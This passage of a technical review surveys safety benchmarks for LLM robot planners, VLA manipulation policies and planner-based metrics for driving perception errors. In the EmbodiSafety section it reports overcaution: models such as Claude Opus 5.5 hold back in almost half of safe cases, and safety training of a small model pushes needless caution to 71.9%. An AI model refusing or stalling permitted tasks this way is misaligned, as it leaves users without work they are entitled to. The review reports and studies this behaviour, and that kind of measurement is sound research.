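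GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. It handled 81.5% of the risks that needed action afterwards, such as turning off a stove, but only 16.7% of those that needed action beforehand, such as cleaning a stained plate. This may be because, as Lu and colleagues suggest, a model can infer from its own list of past actions that the stove is still on, but has to notice the stain in an image.

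Prompting GPT-4o to list the hazards before planning raised the rate at which it took the advance precautions from 16.7% to 44.8%. But it also cut the share of tasks completed to 53.8%, so the share completed safely stayed at 33.8%. The same prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's safe completion rate from 42.5% to 52.5%. When the researchers told the models exactly which safety conditions to meet, GPT-4o completed 67.5% of the tasks safely.

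Lu and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is failing to notice hazards, while Torres-Fonseca and colleagues attribute more of the problem to planning. The difference may come partly from the quality of the warnings. Lu and colleagues gave the planner a correct list of warnings, whereas in SafetyALFRED a second copy of the model supplied them, which raised Qwen's correction rate only from 19.7% to 32.5%. The second copy could also miss hazards, and nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes that had none, so a planner should not follow every warning from such a source.

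Longer tasks make the problem worse even if a model is good at each judgement. Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSafe*, gave models a perfect text description of each scene. Asked about single actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 96.4% of the unsafe ones. The planning tasks had about 12 hazards each. If a planner avoids each hazard with a probability of 0.964, independently of the others, it avoids all twelve with a probability of

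0.964¹² ≈ 0.64

The results roughly matched this. Gemini 3 Pro completed 78.19% of the tasks safely, and every other model stayed below 65%. Gemini's 99.2% recognition rate gives a corresponding estimate of 91%, so missed hazards alone probably do not explain its failures. Some plans may not have finished the task.

### What newer models change

GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer the strongest models, so their scores are weak evidence about the best planners of late 2026. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent comparison because it tests current models and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same tasks. The researchers generated videos of robots at work and took single images and short sequences from them. For each image or sequence, a model had to choose a response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question or adding a safety constraint. It also had to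 explain the risk and propose a suitable next action. A decision counted as correct only if every applicable part was correct. "Needless caution" in the table is the share of safe tasks in which the model did anything other than go ahead.

| Model | Right decisions, images | Right decisions, sequences | Needless caution, images | Needless caution, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 49.2% | 42.1% |
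| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 41.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 60.9% | 52.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 37.0% | 75.4% | 52.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in both SafetyALFRED and the standard IS-Bench test, where it completed 42.5% of tasks safely. Claude Opus 5.5 made about two-thirds more correct decisions than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the sequences, so rerunning IS-Bench and SafetyALFRED with 2026 models would very likely give higher scores, although Cui and colleagues did not do this. SAFEL's best result of 44.75% also looks out of date, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.19% on CAPSafe, whose scenes contain many more hazards. This comparison is rough because the two tests use different tasks and rules.

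The newer models can also be too cautious. Opus 5.5 went ahead in only 4.6% of the single-image cases that called for refusal, a question or a constraint, but it also held back in almost half of the safe ones. An owner might soon switch off such a robot's safety features. Even when GPT-6 Astra correctly identified both a risk in a sequence and the need for a safety constraint, its proposed handling failed in 27.1% of cases.

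Disagreement among people about the right response explains only a small part of Opus 5.5's errors. When three more experts labelled a sample of the single images, their majority choice matched the reference answer 94.0% of the time. Opus 5.5 chose the reference answer in 72.6% of cases.

Openly harmful orders caused little trouble here. Opus 5.5 never went ahead with one, and neither did Gemini 2.5 Pro in the single images. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an older model, so better models can't fully explain why these results differ so much from SafeMind's. Offering "refuse" as a possible answer probably helped.

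Training on examples of safe decisions can improve a small model's decisions but also make it too cautious. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 40,000 such examples. Its share of correct decisions rose from 37.3% to 52.2% on single images and from 13.1% to 27.4% on sequences. But on sequences, it also held back in 71.9% of the safe cases, up from 47.4%. The trained models also handed over to a person too early, when the robot could have recovered by itself.

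### Do simulated kitchens tell us about real robots?

These tests simplify the physical world, so they may measure only how well a model writes about housework. In one of Son and colleagues' action definitions, a robot can place an object on a surface if it is holding the object and the surface is within reach. The definition does not include weight, so a full stockpot is as easy to place as a cup. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), which tests whether a robot's actions cause harm in a simulated home, uses rigid objects with no temperature or contents, so it leaves out hazards such as chemical burns and clothing catching fire. IS-Bench has a more detailed physics simulator, but no people who move around while the robot works.

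The objection is strongest against using a high score as evidence of safety. Text descriptions often reveal the hazard, since a planner that reads "a plate covered with stains" doesn't have to detect the stains. In SafetyALFRED, removing the description cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's corrections by almost half. A real robot also has to deal with poor lighting, blocked views and its own failed grasps. A model that plans well with perfect information could still plan badly under those conditions.

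A low score is more informative than a high one. If a model has a complete and correct description of the kitchen and still leaves the metal spoon in the microwave, a real camera and arm are unlikely to improve its plan. Some failures come from the test itself, such as SAFEL's grammar errors or SafetyALFRED's single accepted action, but these do not explain most of the unsafe plans. Another part of the robot could also stop a bad step before it causes harm, but most of these benchmarks do not include such a safeguard.

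SayCan, which was tested on a real robot, offers some evidence that a robot's planning holds up better in a new place than its ability to carry out the plans. When Ahn and colleagues moved their robot from a mock kitchen to a real office kitchen, the share of correct plans fell only from 84% to 81%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 74% to 60%. For 15 plainly worded instructions, correct plans stayed at 93%, but completed tasks fell from 87% to 47%. The mock kitchen was a physical copy of the office kitchen, so this was a much smaller change than moving from a simulator to a home.

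The researchers deliberately filled the scenes with hazards, so these scores are not accident rates. Suppose a home robot meets a hazard in one task out of 50, and its planner mishandles 40% of them. It would make an unsafe plan once in 125 tasks, or about once a week at 20 tasks a day. If it met a hazard in only one task out of 1,000, it would make an unsafe plan about once every four months. The benchmarks estimate how often a planner mishandles hazards, but not how often a robot in an ordinary home would meet one.

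## Why do robots that reach for the right object still fail to handle it?

SayCan's language model chose the steps and separately trained skills moved the arm, so its developers could count planning errors apart from movement errors. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy outputs only movements, so researchers have to watch where the robot's hand goes to tell whether the policy misinterpreted an instruction or failed to carry it out.

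### How a VLA policy learns to move

Training usually starts from a VLM that has already learned from a huge collection of images and text. Developers then train it on robot recordings, which pair camera images and an instruction with the movements that followed. The first recordings often come from many kinds of robot. Finally, developers fine-tune the model on the specific robot and tasks it will be used for. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider fine-tuning necessary for practical use.

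Policies turn the VLM's output into movement in different ways. RT-2 and OpenVLA divide each part of a movement, such as the turn of the wrist, into small intervals and give each interval its own token, so the model predicts a movement much as it would predict the next word. π0 adds a second, smaller network called an action expert, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk of movements. Its training method, flow matching, mixes a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε:

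x = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). Given x, τ, the images and the instruction, the network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. To control the robot, the network starts from fresh noise and takes several small steps in the direction it predicts.

Photographs and captions show what a milk carton looks like and what people call it, but rarely whether it is full or how hard a hand can squeeze it. Robot recordings could supply this information, but there are far fewer of them, and many policies receive only images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions. These inputs can be identical for a full carton and an empty one.

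The training objective may add to the problem because, in its simplest form, it penalises a 1-centimetre error equally wherever it occurs. A gripper that opens to 8 centimetres has 5 millimetres to spare on each side of a 7-centimetre mug. A 1-centimetre error is harmless halfway across the table, but at the mug it drives a finger into the rim. Both explanations are inferences from how developers train these policies, since the tests described below did not measure force or touch.

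### Approaching, grasping and finishing

Fang and colleagues built INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks, to measure where policies fail. Most tasks ask the robot to put one object on another. Some use objects missing from BridgeV2, the robot recordings on which the researchers fine-tuned π0. Others reword the instruction or add clutter. Each policy attempted every task in 24 arrangements with three random seeds, for a total of 3,600 runs.

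The simulator recorded an approach if the gripper ever came within a small radius of the correct object, and a grasp if the gripper ever held that object. It scored finished tasks separately.

| Policy | Approached | Grasped | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, BridgeV2 recordings only | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| π0, fine-tuned | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
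| Octo Base | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |

The fine-tuned π0 grasped the correct object in about 64% of the runs in which it approached that object, and completed the task in about 56% of the runs in which it grasped the object. Fang and colleagues call this drop from approach to completion the intention-action gap. Octo, the only policy in the table without a vision-language model (VLM), also did much worse at approaching the correct object. This suggests that VLM pretraining helps a robot find the right object, though Octo's much smaller size may also explain the difference.

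Unfamiliar objects explain little of the gap between reaching for the right object and finishing the task. On the original tasks, the fine-tuned π0 approached the right object 99.0% of the time but finished only 47.6% of tasks. It finished 49.3% when the object to pick up was unfamiliar. The policies generally grasped a Coke can, which never appears in BridgeV2, more often than a carrot, which is common there.

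Replacing the destination plate with something like a keyboard sometimes changed the rate of successful grasps by up to 40%, although the robot was picking up the same object. A conventional robot program could use the same grasping routine for both destinations, but in these policies one network produces the whole movement, so a change in one part of the scene can disturb an unrelated part of the task.

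The version of π0 trained only on BridgeV2 recordings did better than the version also pretrained on data from other robots. More robot data therefore doesn't always help, at least when the test closely matches one dataset.

Some failures did come from misunderstanding. When the instruction described an object indirectly and the scene also contained a distracting object, the fine-tuned π0 approached the right object only 38.9% of the time. In one such task, it had to pick up a rabbit's favourite vegetable while a toy rabbit was also on the table. PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, understood such scenes quite well when the researchers questioned it before robot training, so the training may have weakened some of that ability.

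### Why an approach is weak evidence of understanding

The original INT-ACT scenes contain only the object to be moved and its destination, so a policy that went to one of the two at random would approach the correct object half the time, and one that visited both would always be credited with approaching it. Octo Base approached the correct object in 74.7% of these runs but completed the task in only 8.3%.

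Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, tested whether a policy can approach the right object without recognising it. They placed five objects on a simulated table and trained SmolVLA, a small policy, to grasp whichever one the instruction named. During training, each object appeared in only three of five regions. When tested with objects in their training regions, the hand always ended within 5 centimetres of the named object, and the robot grasped it in 44% of runs. With objects in the other two regions, the hand ended near the named object in only 2% of runs and never grasped it, although it picked up another object in 31%. The policy had reached the right objects largely by learning where each one usually stood.

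The same researchers tested π0.5, a newer and stronger version of π0. When each object could appear anywhere within its own 12-by-16-centimetre region, π0.5 ended near the right object in 60% of runs and grasped it in 10%. When objects were scattered over the whole table, those figures fell to 16% and 6%. Finding the right object can therefore be as much of a problem as handling it, at least after narrow training on a single task.

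π0.5 does very well on tasks close to its training. *PACE-Bench* (Ta and Le, 2026) tested it on LIBERO, the most widely used set of simulated tasks for these policies. It finished 97.4% of 380 runs, compared with 71.1% for OpenVLA. It came close to the relevant object in 99.5% of cases and, when the task required a grasp, grasped the object promptly after contact in 94.0%. These results are not comparable with the INT-ACT scores because LIBERO's test scenes are nearly the same as its training scenes.

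The difficulty returns when the robot's hand is more complicated. In *Bridging the Morphology Gap*, a 2026 paper on robot hands with fingers, π0.5 reached the object in 76.0% of runs, grasped it in 73.7% of those runs, and finished the task after 89.7% of the grasps. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 50%. The paper's proposed method raises all three rates, for an overall success rate of about 86%.

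### Do policies just replay what they have memorised?

A rival explanation is that a policy learns one movement for each scene and barely uses the camera or the instruction. A high score on the LIBERO benchmark cannot rule this out. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that in six of the ten tasks in one LIBERO suite, the target object is within 0.7 millimetres of its position in the training recordings in all 50 test arrangements.

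Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found examples of such replay in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot carried out the usual task anyway. In one task suite, moving the objects reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero, while π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time.

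*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made seven kinds of change to the same tasks. The table combines its results for two older policies with results for two newer ones, ABot-M0 from *RoboSeed* (2026) and the model in *ΔWAM* (2026). The comparison is rough because the developers trained the policies differently.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
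| Camera angle | 15.8% | 59.7% | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 60.8% | 96.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 83.9% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

On the unchanged tasks, π0 scored 94.2% and OpenVLA-OFT 97.1%. The newer policies perform better under most changes, but they still fail in more than a third of runs when the camera angle changes. This fits the idea that a policy learns to link positions in the image to positions of the hand, since moving the camera breaks that link. A second camera on the wrist helps because it moves with the hand. Without one, OpenVLA-OFT scored 16.8% under camera changes.

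Success fell almost to zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras. The policies therefore need the images, even if they use them narrowly, and the strongest form of the memorisation theory is wrong.

The evidence is mixed on whether policies follow instructions. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one suite with a blank instruction as with the real one, and when Fei and colleagues named a different object in the same scene, the policies tended to carry out the original task. But in another suite, when Ide and colleagues gave policies the instruction for a different task, the policies completed the requested task in 75.8% to 98.8% of runs and never completed the original one.

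The difference probably comes from the scenes. All ten tasks in Ide's suite share one scene, so only the instruction distinguished them during training. When each scene has only one task, a policy can learn to succeed without using the instruction.

Ide and colleagues also measured how much policies differ in their reliance on familiar positions. They moved the target object by 4 to 12 centimetres, keeping only positions at which a separate policy succeeded at least 75% of the time. On the standard positions, π0.5 succeeded in 98.2% of runs and a policy called X-VLA in 97.8%. On the new positions, π0.5 succeeded in 89.5%, but X-VLA in only 22.1%.

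For that test, both policies carried out ten movements before using a new camera image. When π0.5 carried out fifty, as its public settings specify, it acted on each image for 2.5 seconds in this simulator and scored only 40.2% on the new positions. Some failures that look like memorisation therefore happen because the robot acts for too long on an old image, which a change of settings can fix.

Fine-tuning can make a policy rely more on familiar positions, and testing it only from those positions won't reveal the problem. After Ide and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on extra demonstrations of one task, it still succeeded every time from the standard positions, but its success rate from new positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%.

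The benchmarks also have faults. In LIBERO-Plus, 84.7% of the instructions accidentally include camera settings and other stray text. Removing this text raised one policy's score on one suite from 7.3% to 59.0%, but it changed the scores of eight of the ten policies by at most 8.2 points.

Memorisation may also account for part of the INT-ACT results. A policy could repeat a memorised movement, adjusted slightly to fit the image, and bring the hand within a few centimetres of an object. That counts as an approach, but a grasp needs much more precision. INT-ACT cannot distinguish this failure from one in which the policy locates the object correctly but closes the fingers badly.

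### Checking a movement before making it

Most VLA policies carry out whatever movement they generate. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysReflect-VLA*, add a check before the robot moves. The policy proposes several movements, and a forward model F predicts the state that each would lead to. An inverse model G then works backwards from the predicted change to the movement that would have caused it. For a single step, the score is

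E = ‖a − G(s, F(s, a))‖²

where s is the current state and a the proposed movement. The full score adds this up over several steps, and the robot carries out the proposal with the lowest total.

Suppose the policy proposes lowering the gripper by 3 centimetres when the table is only 1 centimetre below it. A good forward model predicts that the gripper will stop at the table. The inverse model maps that change to a 1-centimetre movement, 2 centimetres less than proposed, so the proposal scores poorly. A proposal to lower the gripper by 1 centimetre would score well.

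After each movement, the system compares the new state with its prediction. If they differ too much, another model writes a short correction, such as "use less force", and adds it to the instruction before the policy tries again.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with five tasks, including putting an object in a drawer and pressing two parts together. With 100 runs per task, average success rose from 74.2% to 79.6% for OpenVLA and from 82.0% to 85.0% for OpenVLA-OFT. If the runs were independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of 2 to 3 points, so OpenVLA's gain is probably real, but OpenVLA-OFT's could be chance.

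The check depends on training its two models, F and G, to agree. Without that part of the training, success with OpenVLA fell to 70.2%, lower than with no check at all. The two models can also agree and both be wrong, for example about the weight of a closed box. If every proposal scores badly, the system may loosen its threshold and act anyway, so it cannot guarantee safety as some safety filters are designed to.

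### Making the movement follow the plan

Some policies first write a short plan, which a second network turns into movement. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) built such a system from π0.5 in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*. Its planner writes a series of waypoints, each with a target position for the arm, a gripper command and a duration.

To find out whether the second network used these targets, the researchers replaced each one with the arm's current position, which should have kept the arm still. The robot's success rate did not change. The network had been using the images and the instruction to work out where to move the arm, and had made almost no use of the targets. If a safety check had moved a target away from somebody's hand, the arm would probably have taken nearly the same path.

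Simply feeding the target waypoint into every layer of the network reduced the success rate to 15%. The distance to a waypoint is roughly the sum of the movements that lead to it, so during training the network can infer much of the correct movement from the waypoint alone. If the waypoint is 10 centimetres away and the network has ten steps, it can move 1 centimetre per step without using the image. On a running robot, the waypoint may be slightly off, and nothing then corrects the error.

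Xie and colleagues therefore limited the target's influence to the early, coarse part of refining a movement. During training, they also added noise to the target and left it out 15% of the time, so the network still had to learn from the images. On LIBERO's longest tasks, success rose from 91.0% to 96.2%. Erasing the targets now reduced success by 7.4 points, which shows that the network was using them. It still finished almost 89% of the tasks without them, so checking the plan would not be enough to know where the arm will go.

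Having the planner write each waypoint in one pass cut planning time on a real two-armed robot from 1.09 to 0.13 seconds and raised the share of time the arms spent moving from 29% to 66%. The faster system succeeded 46 times out of 60, and 51 out of 60 when it was made to follow its targets, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Predicting the outcome first

Other developers train a policy to predict what the scene will look like after a movement, either as an image or in a compressed form. In principle, this should teach the policy more about the effects of contact than copying movements does, because the scene after a cup slips is different from the scene after it stays in the hand.

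A model that has learned from images may predict a result that looks right but that the robot cannot achieve with any movement its body can perform. For instance, it might produce a convincing picture of a jar on a high shelf when the arm is 10 centimetres too short, or when the fingers holding the jar would hit the shelf above. The picture also leaves out the jar's weight. Demonstrations mostly show success, so a model trained on them has few examples of jars slipping and may predict success too often.

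In *UniMPA*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) try to tie predictions to movements that robots have actually made. Their system searches a memory of past recordings for changes similar to the predicted one and for the movements that produced them. A second memory supplies a typical movement as a starting point, which the policy adapts to the current scene. This makes an impossible movement less likely, but a movement that lifted an empty jar may still fail with a full one.

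UniMPA scored 85.3% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 73.6% for π0.5. Fast-WAM, an earlier model that predicts outcomes, scored 59.0% in the same comparison, so prediction alone does not guarantee improvement. Comparisons between papers are less reliable, because *ΔWAM* reports 85.7% for π0.5 on the same benchmark, which would put π0.5 slightly ahead of UniMPA. The ΔWAM model, which also predicts outcomes, scored 87.8% overall but only 58.4% when the layout of the objects changed.

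*Act with Intent* (2026) made a more direct comparison by adding training on future outcomes to one policy, GR00T-N1.7. Average success over four simulated tasks rose from 64.3% to 68.0%. The whole gain came from one task, where success rose from 36.0% to 60.7%, while the other three scores fell slightly.

### When a failed grasp is dangerous

All these scores measure whether the robot finished the task, not whether it did so safely. A gripper that closes on air above an empty table hurts nobody, but elsewhere the same miss can knock over a pan of hot oil or push a knife toward someone. A robot can also do damage and still finish its task, for example by sweeping a glass onto the floor before putting the right cup on the shelf.

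A policy that succeeds more often can still cause more harm. Suppose one policy finishes 97% of its tasks but drops the object in half of its failures. Another finishes only 80%, but it usually stops before touching anything and drops the object in one failure out of twenty. The first drops 1.5 objects per 100 tasks and the second drops 1. Most people would prefer the first policy for handling plastic bowls, but they might prefer the second for handling boiling water.

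The stage at which a policy fails also matters, because a robot cannot drop a glass it has not yet grasped. In tests by Ta and Le, about half of OpenVLA's 110 failures came before it had a proper grasp, compared with only three of π0.5's ten. Five of π0.5's failures came while it was placing or inserting the object. That is far fewer than OpenVLA's 33 at that stage, but even a few can do damage, because a glass that falls 80 centimetres hits the floor at about 4 metres per second.

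Robots can also handle objects roughly in runs that count as successes. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, describe a run in which π0.5 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate, which LIBERO counts as a success. When they changed the camera angle in one suite, π0.5 and another policy, VLANeXt, had almost the same success rate, 69.7% and 68.0%. But in its successful runs, π0.5's movements were typically 24.1% jerkier than with the normal camera, and its gripper opened and closed 37.8% more. The increases for VLANeXt were only 3.2% and 2.5%.

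Extra gripper movement can mean that the robot dropped an object or that it made a harmless second attempt. Higham and colleagues note that telling these apart would require measurements designed for each task. To show that a policy handles objects safely, a test would need to record drops, spills, collisions and the force of each contact, in successful runs as well as failed ones.

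## How can dangerous perception errors be found before deployment?

A robot can handle objects roughly without lowering its success rate. The usual score for a car's object detector has a similar weakness because it counts errors regardless of what each one would make the car do.

### Two missed cars with the same score

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a category, a position and a confidence between 0 and 1. To score the detector, a program compares these boxes with boxes people drew on the same recording. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Accepting less confident boxes usually raises recall but lowers precision. Average precision combines the two measures by averaging precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect detector scores 1.

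Standard detection scores don't measure how dangerous an error is. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) shows this by comparing a missed car parked 50 metres away in the next lane with a missed car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Suppose two detectors each find nine of the ten cars on a street and report no false ones, but one misses the parked car and the other misses the car ahead. Both score 0.9, because each has perfect precision up to a recall of 0.9.

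The nuScenes detection score, named after a widely used set of driving recordings, is somewhat better than average precision. Half of it is average precision, and the other half depends on errors in properties such as position, size and heading. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 detectors in a full driving system in the CARLA simulator and found that this score predicted driving quality better than average precision did. But the score barely depends on context. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) removed five vehicles at a time from a scene and found that the score stayed about the same whether those vehicles were near or far, fast or slow.

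### Scoring an error by how it changes the plan

Philion and colleagues proposed running one planner twice, first on the objects that are really there and then on the objects that the detector reports. Their planner is a neural network trained on recorded drives. For each moment in the next few seconds, it gives a probability for every place the car might be. The planning KL-divergence (PKL) adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

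PKL = Σ D( p(x | o\*, Δ) ‖ p(x | ô, Δ) )

Here o\* stands for the true objects, ô for the detected ones and x for the car's position after a time Δ, and the sum runs over all the values of Δ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

If perception is perfect, the two distributions are identical and PKL is zero.

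In a simplified example, a car can be in one of two places at a given moment, either behind a broken-down van or further along the lane. Given the true objects, the planner puts the car behind the van with probability 0.9. If the detector misses the van, that probability falls to 0.1, and D is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a car in a nearby car park, the probability might only fall from 0.9 to 0.89, and D is about 0.0005. Average precision would treat the two misses alike.

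PKL also picks out dangerous phantoms, which are objects the detector reports that don't exist. The worst error it found in a leading detector of the time was a false vehicle directly in front of the car, which made it look as if the truck ahead was reversing.

To check the measure against human judgement, Philion and colleagues chose 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes score differed on which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. Paid online raters gave 730 responses, 79% of which matched PKL's ranking. Some raters may have misunderstood the task, though, since a few described collisions instead of detection errors.

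However, a changed plan is not always a worse one. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) illustrates this with traffic cones. A falsely detected cone may send the car on a long detour, which changes the plan a lot but harms nobody. A real cone detected slightly out of place may change the car's path by only a few centimetres, yet cause the car to hit it. A car may also be able to pass an obstacle equally well on either side, so an error that makes it switch sides does no harm, although PKL would be high.

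Their alternative, which they call TIP after the paper's title, applies to planners that give each action a utility, a number for how good its result would be. Let a\* be the best action in the true scene and a any other action. Then

TIP = minₐ { [U_seen(a\*) − U_seen(a)] − [U_true(a\*) − U_true(a)] }

where U_true is the expected utility given the true scene and U_seen the expected utility given the detected one. The score is zero for perfect perception, and it becomes more negative as the error shifts the planner's comparison away from the right action.

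In one example, hitting a cone carries a penalty of 10 points and braking hard carries a penalty of 5. The cone is actually at the side of the road, so driving on carries no penalty and is 5 points better than braking. The detector places the cone in the car's path, so driving on appears to carry a 10-point penalty, which makes it 5 points worse than braking. The comparison has shifted by 10 points against driving on, so TIP is −10.

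Li and Yang, who work at the self-driving company QCraft, also asked ten drivers to compare pairs of scenes on which the measures disagreed. The drivers preferred TIP to PKL by 61% to 39%, a much narrower margin than PKL's over the nuScenes score. For a car that needed about 30 metres to stop, TIP rated a missed obstacle at 30 metres as worse than one at 20, because the car would have hit the nearer one even after detecting it. PKL missed this distinction and always rated the nearer one as worse.

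TIP can give the same score to a minor error and a much more harmful one, as a small change to the cone example shows. Suppose the object is a person, and the car loses 100 points for hitting them. If the detector falsely detects a person in the car's path, the car brakes unnecessarily and loses 5 points. If it misses a real person there, the car hits them and loses 95 points more than if it had braked. TIP is −100 in both cases because it measures how far the error shifts the comparison between braking and driving on, not how much worse the wrong choice is.

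Both measures also depend on the planner, so scores from different planners aren't comparable, and a detector that works well with one car's planner may work less well with another's. Schreier and colleagues warn against relying on planner-based measures alone, but these measures are still useful alongside detection scores. When Li and Yang trained a detector for 15 rounds, its nuScenes score tended to keep rising, but neither PKL nor TIP improved much after the seventh.

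### Scoring an error by the braking it would demand

Kaul and colleagues do without a planner and treat missed objects and phantoms separately. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. If the object moves at a steady speed, this is the earlier stopping formula turned round:

a = u² / ( 2(R − ut) )

where R is the distance to the object, u the speed at which the car is closing in on it and t the car's reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. The maximum deceleration rate (MDR) is the highest value that a reaches while the object remains undetected, and they count 4 metres per second squared or more as critical. At 8 metres per second (18 miles per hour), a stationary car missed at 10 metres demands 4.2, which is critical. At 50 metres it would demand only 0.7, even if it stood in the same lane.

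A phantom's false speed reduction (FSR) is the average braking needed to avoid it multiplied by the time it lasts. In one recording, a phantom stayed ahead of the car for 19 seconds. Avoiding it never required more than gentle braking, 1.6 metres per second squared, but its FSR was 7.2 metres per second, or 16 miles per hour of needless slowing. A third measure, lateral evasion acceleration, is the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object. For one missed car, braking would have required the full 10 metres per second squared that the method allows, but steering would have required only about 0.5. The calculation does not check whether the next lane is free.

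Kaul and colleagues applied the measures to three detection systems and two sets of recordings. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the critical thresholds. The table shows the results for cars in the nuScenes recordings.

| System | Phantom cars | Total needless slowing (m/s) | Missed cars | Critical misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 696 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 764 |
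| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 919 |

CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but its phantoms would have slowed the car less. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms but the largest number of critical misses. All three used the same confidence threshold, which is stricter for some detectors than for others, so these results don't show that BEVFusion is the most dangerous system.

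The count of critical misses is also much too high. About 90% of the cars counted as critical misses were outside the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. The method first checks whether two vehicles could physically meet within five seconds, but it has no information about lanes or road edges, so it includes cars on the far side of the road. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures to pick out recordings for closer review, not to certify a car as safe. The measures seem well suited to this review, since a team can check several hundred flagged misses more easily than tens of thousands of errors.

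A perception system can score well on detection and still cause a crash. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for sets of perception errors that would score well but make a planner break a driving rule, such as the rule against collisions. They found such sets for two planners in all five simulated traffic scenarios. Most scored above the 99th percentile of the BEVFusion detector's scores on real recordings. In a left turn, one missed detection out of 390 and position errors averaging 6 centimetres were enough to make a planner break a rule.

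Such errors may be very rare in practice. When Sadeghi and colleagues changed the errors slightly at random, most of the failures disappeared, so each failure seems to need a particular combination of small mistakes at the wrong moment. But nobody knows how many such combinations there are, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not calculate the total probability of encountering one.

### From recordings to simulators and real trials

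Detection scores, PKL and the braking measures are all open-loop, meaning they test a model on recordings that its outputs can't affect. They take little compute and are exactly repeatable, but they can't show whether a car would recover from an error. Suppose two driving models are always one degree off in their heading, but one alternates between left and right while the other always errs to the left. The average size of their errors on a recording is the same, but on a road the first would stay in its lane, while the second would drift out unless it corrected itself.

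Several experiments have found that a model's errors on recordings are a poor guide to how well it drives. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found only a very weak correlation between a model's average squared error on recordings and its driving performance in a simulator. The comparison covered 45 models, and even the best open-loop measure, calculated without letting the model drive, predicted driving only loosely, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020). *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested more simulated towns and more measures of driving, and found an even weaker relationship. Giving more weight to errors in situations where the model was uncertain raised the correlation by 13% in the CARLA simulator, but models still need to be tested by letting them drive.

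A closed-loop simulator can repeat a dangerous situation a thousand times without hurting anybody, and it can count collisions directly, but it relies on models of the other drivers, the sensors and the physics. Real trials don't depend on these models, but each one takes time and somebody has to reset the scene afterwards. Most papers on robot policies report only 20 to 40 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). It therefore makes sense to use recordings to find suspicious errors, simulation to learn which of them cause collisions, and real trials to check the simulator.

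### Where simulators go wrong

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tasks designed to copy two common laboratory set-ups. SIMPLER shows how much a simulator has to simplify. Its physics engine advances in 2-millisecond steps and handles mostly rigid objects, but real fingertips and food packets bend, which spreads a contact over a larger area and changes how quickly the force builds up. Each simulated object usually has a uniform density, taken from a web search or a language model, and a friction value typical of its material.

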